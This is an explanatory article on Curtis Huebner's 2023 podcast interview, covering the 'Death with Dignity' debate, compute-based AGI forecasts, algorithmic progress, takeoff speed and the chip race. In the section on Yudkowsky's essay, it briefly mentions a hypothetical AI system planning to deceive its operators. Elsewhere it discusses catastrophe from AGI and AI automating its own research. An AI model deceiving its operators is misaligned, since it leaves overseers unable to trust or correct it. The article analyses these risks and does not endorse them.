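# Curtis Huebner's 2023 Inside View interview on AI timelines, doom and alignment at EleutherAI

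## Who Curtis Huebner is, and his 2022 reply to "Death with Dignity"

On 16 July 2023, *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi's podcast about AI and its risks, released an interview with Curtis Huebner that runs about 90 minutes. Huebner, known online as AI_WAIFU, was then head of alignment at EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies open AI models. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2028 and put the probability of doom at 90%. In his collected episode notes, Trazzi (2024) summarizes these views as AGI "4-5 years away" and humanity 90% "toast".

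Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so two people who agree about the technology may still forecast dates years apart. Two months before the Huebner interview, Trazzi devoted an episode to a proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo, who calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to work. A one-minute AGI could arrive long before a one-month AGI. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, often given as a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance of AGI reaches one half. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

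### EleutherAI and Huebner's place in it

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers set out to make a public replica of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. They wanted people outside companies to be able to study a model that capable, partly to examine its dangers. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest open model of its kind.

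Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, recalled that volunteers did the enjoyable work but often left dull tasks, such as fixing bugs or collecting data, undone. In *The View from 30,000 Feet*, a retrospective from early 2023, EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit institute because most contributors could not keep up frontier research on top of a forty-hour job. More than twenty regular contributors were now working on research full-time. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, Stella Biderman, Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the institute, with Biderman as executive director and head of research, Huebner as head of alignment and Purohit as head of engineering.

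Huebner took over alignment at EleutherAI after its founders had left to work on alignment elsewhere. Leahy and Sid Black had started Conjecture, an alignment company, though Leahy kept a seat on EleutherAI's board. In *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, a plan he posted on 3 May, Huebner (2023) recalled that alignment had at first been a side interest, with one discussion channel among many. More channels followed, and members set up reading groups. In the copy on EleutherAI's blog, *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, he said that all the previous founders had gone into full-time alignment research at Conjecture and OpenAI. Leahy similarly said that four of five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment. EleutherAI still exists, with 15 full- and part-time staff, and safety is one of its three areas of work.

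Huebner taught himself deep learning before joining the group. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, his AI_WAIFU account has comments but no posts. Some are technical, on how to learn a reward from examples or how an agent's preferences might drift once it can modify them. In another, he criticised an organisation that paid 30% below industry rates while describing its mission as the fate of billions of galaxies. If those were the stakes, he wrote, it should not try to save money on talent. In the comment that made the account known, he similarly called for effort to match the stakes. Most of the interview's first ten minutes are about that comment.

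### Yudkowsky's essay

The comment was a reply to "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to work on alignment. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it, and that he saw no rescue coming from elsewhere. He gave the schemes of Paul Christiano, another prominent theorist, no chance of working in time. He thought Chris Olah's research into the insides of neural networks might, at best, let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system was possibly planning to deceive its operators. He expected management to carry on anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he predicted, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world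 perhaps a year later.

Anyone who believes this has trouble finding a reason to work, because doubling a chance of survival that rounds to 0% still gives a chance that rounds to 0%. Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival instead, and called that quantity dignity.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. Odds of survival of 1 to 9 are a 10% chance. Double them to 2 to 9 and the chance becomes 2 in 11, or about 18%. If the logarithm is taken to base 2, every doubling of the odds adds exactly one bit, wherever the starting point lies:

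| Odds of survival | Probability | Odds after one more bit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |

The same bit adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival in the top row and almost seventeen points in the bottom one. Ten doublings turn odds of 1 to 999 into 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. After five doublings, though, the chance of survival is still only about 3%, so people who watch only the probability will think for a long time that they are achieving nothing. Yudkowsky did not expect ten doublings. He predicted a handful of projects that would add a few bits, then more bad news, and then everyone's death. But he said that if he turned out to be wrong about the world in some lucky way, humanity's ability to use that luck would depend on how much dignity it had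 already earned.

Yudkowsky denied that this was surrender. Most of the essay is a set of invented questions and answers, and in one of them he called it ridiculous to think that dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle, because giving up would not raise the log odds. He argued mainly against self-deception. Some people, he wrote, respond to each piece of bad news by assuming it is false, on the grounds that if it were true they would be doomed regardless. Each such assumption shrinks the set of possible worlds in which their plan makes sense. A plan that rests on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, fits fewer than one world in a hundred. Yudkowsky thought such plans were often harmful as well as useless, since they take resources from work that fits the likelier worlds. He also argued against lying to keep spirits up and against extreme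 acts that break ordinary ethics, because neither would save anyone.

Still, the essay reads as mourning. Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on survival, and said that after years of exhausting effort he was "trying a little less hard". He ended with an exchange about the publication date that left open how much of the essay was a joke.

### Huebner's objections

After a polite opening, Huebner, posting as AI_WAIFU, answered "Fuck. That. Noise.", which Trazzi later used in a chapter title. He wrote that whatever the odds, and whatever the best course of action, he could not describe himself as helping humanity die with dignity, because on an emotional level that was "tantamount to giving up". He conceded to Yudkowsky that the goal might recommend sensible actions on paper, but objected to its effect on anyone who held it.

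He thought that aiming for dignity would make him work less. He described motivation as a bargain with the animal part of his brain, which has to agree to spend the calories. That part would exert itself for a "catgirl volcano lair", his comic shorthand for a future worth having, but not for dignity. He suspected that other people were similar. He also imagined looking back from a world that had survived, and did not want dignity to have been his aim.

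Huebner's remaining worry was the essay's effect on readers. Yudkowsky had relied on second-order effects, the indirect consequences that people overlook when they talk themselves into reckless schemes. Huebner replied that the essay had its own second-order effect of pushing people towards "ineffective doomerism", in which they would absorb the despair and skip the dignified work. He also thought Yudkowsky was an odd person to be spreading it, since he had written *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero does not accept defeat. Huebner ended by promising to think carefully, make a plan, put on some stirring music and get to work.

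### The replies

Vaniver, another LessWrong user, answered with a story about a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. Over the years the evidence gets worse, but the stakes feel too high to give up. Vaniver thought this person should scale back the ambition in response to the evidence, and perhaps invent a flying car instead. Vaniver read Yudkowsky as telling people what their real position was, so that they could stop attempting plans far beyond their reach. The analogy is a good argument against wishful planning, but it fits survival less well. A flying car is worth having even if nobody ever builds a time machine, and it is hard to name a smaller prize of that kind when the alternative is extinction. A bit of log odds is worth something mainly because it might contribute to survival, unless one values dignity for its own sake.

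Others disputed Huebner's view of how the essay affects people. One commenter found it a relief to stop pretending that a plan would work, and reported more creativity "near the ground", while agreeing that passive doomerism exists and is bad. A user called deepy felt more motivated by the thought of dying soon, and thought that looking for a way to prevent catastrophe could be more worthwhile than staying in a well-paid job. Someone else had decided to try to solve alignment because the essay, together with a technical report, had shown them that nobody knew how. But one reader said that the essay's popularity made them feel they were going crazy, and when another remarked that some people can see almost no chance of success and still keep fighting, the user lc replied that in their experience most people cannot. These few comments show that the essay did not demoralise everyone, but they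 come from people who chose to post on a forum, so they cannot settle which reaction was more common.

A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both the essay and the comment, but thought Huebner's strategy risked losing sight of reality and Yudkowsky's risked losing the will to act. The colleague advised readers to try each attitude and keep whichever worked for them. That is sensible advice for an individual, but it leaves Huebner's worry about readers mostly unanswered, because many people who read an essay by the best-known person in the field will not try both.

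In an earlier episode, Leahy described the difference to Trazzi more formally. He suggested that people like AI_WAIFU give zero value to every future in which humanity loses, whereas he and Yudkowsky give partial credit according to how close humanity came to winning. He compared this to reward shaping, a technique used when training an AI agent by trial and error. An agent rewarded only at the very end of a hard task may never learn anything, so engineers add small rewards for progress along the way. Leahy thought giving partial credit was healthier for people too. He said it also helped them keep their judgement, since people who feel that something must be done at once come up with ideas like blowing up TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

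The two measures still rank plans the same way when the plans' effects are known, because log odds rise whenever the probability of survival rises. The choice of measure does change how a year of work feels when it has raised that probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. One commenter proposed replacing the word "dignity" with "heroism" in Yudkowsky's essay and leaving the rest alone, expecting this to motivate people better without making the essay less accurate. If that is right, the disagreement was about the name and the mood, and the forecast didn't need to change.

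One user in the thread, RHollerith, missed this and gave Yudkowsky's view more weight because of his long experience trying to help others work on the problem. Yudkowsky's colleague replied that AI_WAIFU's claim was about the best attitude for clear thinking and motivation, not about p(doom). Another user, Aiyen, took AI_WAIFU's comment as a statement of values, which the difficulty of the problem could not refute.

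Huebner's 2023 estimate supports the colleague's reading. A 90% probability of doom leaves survival odds of 1 to 9, the middle row of the table. That is much better than Yudkowsky's "0%" chance of survival. If the zero stood for one chance in a thousand, their estimates were almost seven bits apart. But both men expected humanity to lose, even though Huebner had rejected the language of dying with dignity. The colleague had remarked in 2022 that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky.

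## The forecast of AGI around 2028

Huebner's estimate of four to five years, counted from July 2023, puts AGI between mid-2027 and mid-2028. His median was around 2028, and he said it used to be 2027.

He and Trazzi discussed the date in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They spent about fifteen minutes on how much compute a dangerous system would need, how large the model would have to be, how Huebner modelled these requirements, and why his estimate might be wrong. Doubts about the estimate led them to discuss a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, the best-known attempt to forecast AI from compute.

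Larger models take more compute to train. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Given a guess at how large a dangerous model would be and how much data it would need, a forecaster can calculate the compute and then estimate when a developer could pay for it.

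### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she explained that she had in mind a single trained model, general enough to cause such a change but not necessarily a full AGI. She used the date when somebody could afford to train that model as a proxy for the date of transformative AI, and said the real date might be earlier or later.

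Cotra began by estimating the compute that such a model would require with only the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew how to build one, so she used quantities from biology as guides, which she called anchors. The lowest anchor is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in 10⁹ seconds, or roughly thirty years. The highest anchor is the computation done over evolution by all the nervous systems that led to humans, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

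The remaining anchors lie between these extremes. One bases the number of parameters on the amount of information in the human genome. Three others assume a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain does, and extrapolate how much data it would need. They differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This ranges from seconds to years, and longer times require more computation. Cotra gave these three most of the weight, and combined all the anchors into one probability distribution that covers many powers of ten.

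She then projected three trends. The yearly factors in the last column follow from her assumptions.

| Trend | Assumption in 2020 | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | double every 2.5 years | 1.3 |
| Compute needed for a given result | halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubles every 2 years up to a ceiling | 1.4 |

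Cheaper hardware and larger budgets raise the compute a developer can afford, while better algorithms lower the compute the model requires. The probability that transformative AI is possible by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount of compute a developer can afford that year. The 2020 estimate had that probability passing one half around 2050.

Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. In November 2023, a few months after Huebner's interview, she discussed timelines in writing with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. *AI Timelines*, their dialogue, opens with each person's median for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Huebner's forecast was close to Kokotajlo's. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used models centred on compute,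 so a forecast of 2028 depends more on the inputs than on the method.

The weakest input in the 2020 report was the speed of algorithmic progress, for which Cotra had only one study to go on. Suppose a model requires a million times the compute a developer can afford. At the rates in the table, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 a year and closes in a little over fifteen years. If algorithms cut the requirement sixfold each year and the other rates stay the same, it closes in less than six. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress can therefore put a forecast off by a decade, even if its estimates for brains, chips and budgets are right.

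### A worked example with 400,000 H100s

The H100 was Nvidia's standard chip for training large models in 2023, and companies were racing to buy it. The following calculation is an illustration and not Huebner's own. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Let 400,000 of them run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

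400,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

The imaginary run is about fifty times larger than an estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, repeated on a podcast a rumour that the training cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. An A100 does about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so with the same utilisation and 100 days of training, the cluster would do about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

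Aschenbrenner also described the trend that made such runs look likely. For almost a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. GPT-4 reportedly finished the main part of its training in 2022. Four more years of growth at that pace would bring the largest runs to 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026, about twice the hypothetical run.

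Anthropic's models were much smaller than that. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so 400,000 H100s could train almost fourteen such models at once. The 10²⁶ figure is less than four times the estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model.

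According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" models need not include the largest ones. He suspected that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10²⁶, and guessed that a bigger model due to start training in January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. This outsider's guess is almost exactly the size of the imaginary run. Even if he is right, developers have reached the abilities of 2026 with much less compute than the old trend implied.

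### What better algorithms do to a compute forecast

Kaplan's explanation is that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had tried to measure that progress from public data a year earlier, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Test scores are hard to compare over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right on the older tests. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty. When the two numbers are equal, the AI model should score 50%. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks.

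They then related capability to training compute with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability and F is the number of training operations. The slope k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C fixed while b rises by that much, the logarithm of F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. Since e to the power 1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

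The same equation helps explain how small training runs could produce strong models. Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65. With k at 0.168 and no change in algorithms, a developer would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute to reach GPT-5's score, or more than 10²⁸ operations by the estimate above.

Sixfold is a rough figure. The oldest of the three Llama generations gives fivefold a year, the next fourfold and the newest twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the newest generation's result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Because yearly gains compound, 10²⁶ operations would match about 2 × 10²⁸ with the old methods after three years of sixfold gains, but only 6 × 10²⁷ after three years of fourfold gains.

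Another difficulty is the assumption that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations do little for small training runs, or even harm them, and help more as compute grows. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore depend on larger training runs, and would slow down if developers stopped scaling them up.

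Developers also use much of their compute outside the final training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Researchers need chips to test algorithms, and developers need them to run the finished models for customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute used in a single training run has become a poor guide to capability, but this does not show that chips no longer matter.

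In a forecast like Huebner's, any threshold set in 2023 and stated in raw operations therefore began going out of date immediately. If the threshold was right for the methods of 2023, developers should be able to reach the same capability three years later with a small fraction of the compute. This favours earlier dates, including 2028 over 2050. It also makes the forecast less certain, because outsiders can count chips but have to infer the quality of algorithms from benchmark scores. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress may speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

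### The 2028 median in December 2026

The period Huebner forecast has not yet passed, and progress since his interview has been fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

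Models now act as agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, and the one from November scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

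Whether this is nearly AGI depends on the definition. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Current models do not meet that definition, because top experts can design and develop AI models, while Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Long projects that involve other people are harder to judge. Kwa notes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the tasks in a well-known test suite from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, are all self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. A model could do well on those tasks and still be unable to replace an employee. In Ngo's terms, today's models may be close to a one-hour AGI in some fields, but nobody has shown that they are a one-month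 AGI across most fields.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast an earlier milestone, which they call the Automated Coder. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

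In the summer they changed their method. They had been extrapolating time horizons, the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they and their colleague Brendan Halstead instead gave most weight to coding uplift, how much faster engineers work with AI than without it.

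The simplest version of their model uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thinks AI makes engineers about twice as fast (an uplift of about 2), the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The table repeats this calculation for two other starting points that Kokotajlo discusses, counting the months from the summer of 2026.

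| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months to 20× | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | second half of 2027 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | spring of 2028 |
| 1.04× | low end of a METR study | 44 | early 2030 |

The survey figure is probably too high, since employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. The true figure is probably between the two, but the dates are still more than two years apart, and all of them depend on the five-month doubling continuing.

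Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that his methods agreed. He got roughly the same date from uplift, time horizons, company revenue and a comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario he and Lifland published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They estimate that the real world has moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But the methods are less independent than they look, because Kokotajlo chose many of the inputs himself and, by the update's own account, existing views may have influenced such choices.

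Lifland is more cautious and lengthens the model's forecast to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of useful training data. He did the same with their previous model, which predicted a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, for December 2028. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate than the model's date. Halstead also found the model too confident, and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

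All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so government action to slow it would push the dates back. They also concern the Automated Coder, a milestone that comes before AGI. If the Automated Coder arrives in the spring of 2028, AGI by the demanding definition arrives that year only if the remaining steps take months. A date of 2028 is easier to defend under the looser definition, an AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

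In 2025 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had also worked at Epoch AI, argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that AGI would take about three more decades. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* recounts another discussion from that year, in which Erdil gave roughly 2055 to 2060 as his median for when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. An economy could take years to reorganise around an AI that can already do the work, but this explains only part of the disagreement. When Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question about remote jobs in 2023, their medians were still 36 years apart.

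The models of 2026 have made the long forecasts harder to defend, but they have not yet shown that Huebner's was right. Kokotajlo's own forecasts suggest how much precision to expect. In November 2023 his estimate of four years pointed to late 2027, and by September 2025, when he spoke to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, his median for AGI was 2029. Huebner's 2028 lies between those dates, which differ by less than the uncertainty in either.

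## Takeoff, the chip race and the 90% probability of doom

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which a forecast of AGI in 2028 doesn't specify. Huebner's interview contrasts two views of what determines this speed. On the software view, AI that does AI research quickly improves its own algorithms on existing chips. On the hardware view, the speed depends on the supply of compute, and chips take time to make, install and power. In his episode notes, Trazzi lists only the topics for most of the takeoff discussion and doesn't say which view Huebner preferred.

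### When software can accelerate on its own

Suppose a company has fully automated its research and buys no more chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is exactly 1, the company must do as much research as everyone has done so far to double its efficiency. It then has twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes just as long. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency needs less than a doubling of total effort, so the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but the doublings slow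 down.

In symbols, efficiency S equals Iʳ, where I is total effort and grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold gain per year, or one doubling every 141 days, and shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
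|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 9.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.3 years |

The initial speedup from automation matters too. All ten doublings would fit into one year if automation initially made research 2.4 times as fast with r at 1.2, or 9.5 times as fast with r at 0.8. A company with enough AI researchers could therefore have a year of very rapid progress even if r were below 1, though progress would then slow. If r is above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency, so it has to stop holding as algorithms approach their limits.

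Outsiders have trouble estimating r because companies keep their best algorithms and much of their research secret. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has instead estimated what the whole feedback loop would produce. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he gave a median of "four or five years of AI progress in a single year" once AI matches the best human researchers. He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. For comparison, he noted that Anthropic's Mythos 5 came a little over three years after GPT-4. Four years of sixfold annual gains is about ten doublings, so his estimate amounts to fitting the last column of the table into twelve months. Software would have to improve even more than that, to make up for the compute that four ordinary years would have added.

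Greenblatt's main reason is that AI research is easy to practise. A developer can have a model train a tiny model on eight chips, reward it for a good result, and repeat this across many kinds of task. Researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal, which is often impossible with a mathematical proof. They can also usually combine improvements in machine learning. He admits the skill may not transfer perfectly to research on large models.

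The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why progress had not already been faster if breakthroughs depend mainly on intelligence. Developers could have trained models to reason step by step with much less compute than they eventually used, but nobody made it work until compute was plentiful. Greenblatt had explained the delay differently, saying that the idea was available early but required many small technical choices to make it work, and that researchers had easier gains to pursue. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute, researchers and ideas all grew together. Patel also wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected a shortage of data from human experts to hold AI back, which would slow the loop even if chips were abundant.

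Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) makes a related objection using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a job cannot go faster, speeding up everything else makes the whole job at most 1/f times as fast. For example, if a quarter of the time between two models goes to a final training run that AI cannot shorten, even instant research would make the cycle only four times as fast. Companies can raise this limit by choosing shorter runs, but they still have to test ideas on real chips.

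### Chips and rivals

Huebner and Trazzi discussed the two views of takeoff, then the 400,000 H100s that Nvidia was producing and the prospect of AIs soon working on their own source code. They then considered whether fully automating research with more compute could cause a fast takeoff. This question connects the software and hardware views. Companies may buy chips to serve customers or train ordinary models, but the same chips determine how many AI researchers they can run once research is automated. A large stock of chips raises the starting speed, which can produce a burst of progress whatever the value of r.

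The interview then turned to technology companies, governments and militaries, which were all seeing AI capabilities that they did not have. Those that fear falling behind have a reason to order chips before knowing exactly what to do with them, and a large order gives their rivals the same reason.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, described the current form of this race in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Until recently he directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. He said customers choose the best model, so even a small lead brings a large share of the market. Military rivals can't be sure who is ahead, because a government can hide a data centre under a mountain. Dalrymple hopes this uncertainty will discourage a first strike, but it also makes an agreement to slow down hard to trust.

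He thinks such an agreement stopped being realistic after Reuters reported, at the end of 2025, on a Chinese project to end the country's reliance on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Even if the project fails, China's leaders have less reason to accept limits while they are behind if they believe it might succeed.

The supply of chips could still slow everyone down. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander lists a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 as one thing that could delay AI more than he expects, if algorithmic progress turns out to have depended on growing compute. Huebner's median for AGI falls at about the same time, so AI might become able to do research just as the chips for its experiments become scarce.

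Competition also affects what developers should publish. Huebner and Trazzi spent about five minutes on open and closed models, and separated mundane considerations from apocalyptic ones. The mundane ones include competition, ordinary misuse and research by outsiders, on which EleutherAI had built its reputation. The apocalyptic one is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so one mistaken release of a sufficiently dangerous system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Somebody could consistently support releasing GPT-NeoX-20B and oppose releasing a model able to automate AI research. With AGI expected around 2028, that person would have to change policy within a few years. Dalrymple now favours a US–Chinese agreement in which both countries would stop releasing their most advanced models openly and offer them only behind filters that block catastrophic uses.

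### Self-improvement in 2026

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

By September, DeepMind's AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes, Huxiu reports. But only 11.9% of merge requests, the sets of changes submitted for inclusion in the shared code, counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The remaining 88.1% needed people to set the direction, correct mistakes or rewrite important parts. That figure shows that people were still involved in most of the work, but it is a poor measure of how much labour they did, since it counts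 a change that took three short instructions the same as one that took a week of rewriting.

In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he did not claim that this process runs on its own.

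The October and November statements are compatible, because AI can help with every stage of a project while people, experiments and training runs still limit its speed. The code figures also end in September, and DeepMind released its four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so the effect may have grown. But unlike the October report, the phrase "a major factor" doesn't measure the rate of progress. Another reason for caution is that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists DeepMind's safety thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch gave a probability of about 31% that DeepMind would report crossing one before the end of 2027.

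An assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR gives more evidence of acceleration at the company. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI added about 0.8 years of progress to the year. This is a large effect, but far smaller than the one Greenblatt expects after full automation. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

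METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), however, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. METR found this puzzling, since one team had used a simple model and very little computation to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. Companies may be keeping their gains private, or a few striking results may not mean faster progress overall.

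*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice. It proposes tracking other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. If that share kept rising, it would be a sign that machines were replacing people. But these figures would not measure r directly while companies keep buying chips. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI speeds up research at some companies, but no company has tested whether progress would accelerate with its hardware held fixed.

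### What the 90% covers

In his summary, Trazzi says humanity is 90% "toast", but he doesn't give an end date, define "toast" or specify whether the 90% assumes that somebody builds AGI.

Huebner's median forecast gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the probability of doom by then could not be above 50%, so his 90% figure must either assume that AGI is built or cover a much longer period, by the end of which AGI is at least 90% likely. If the figure assumes AGI, preventing AGI could still avert the catastrophe in most of the cases it counts. If it already includes the chance that governments prevent AGI, Huebner thought they would probably fail.

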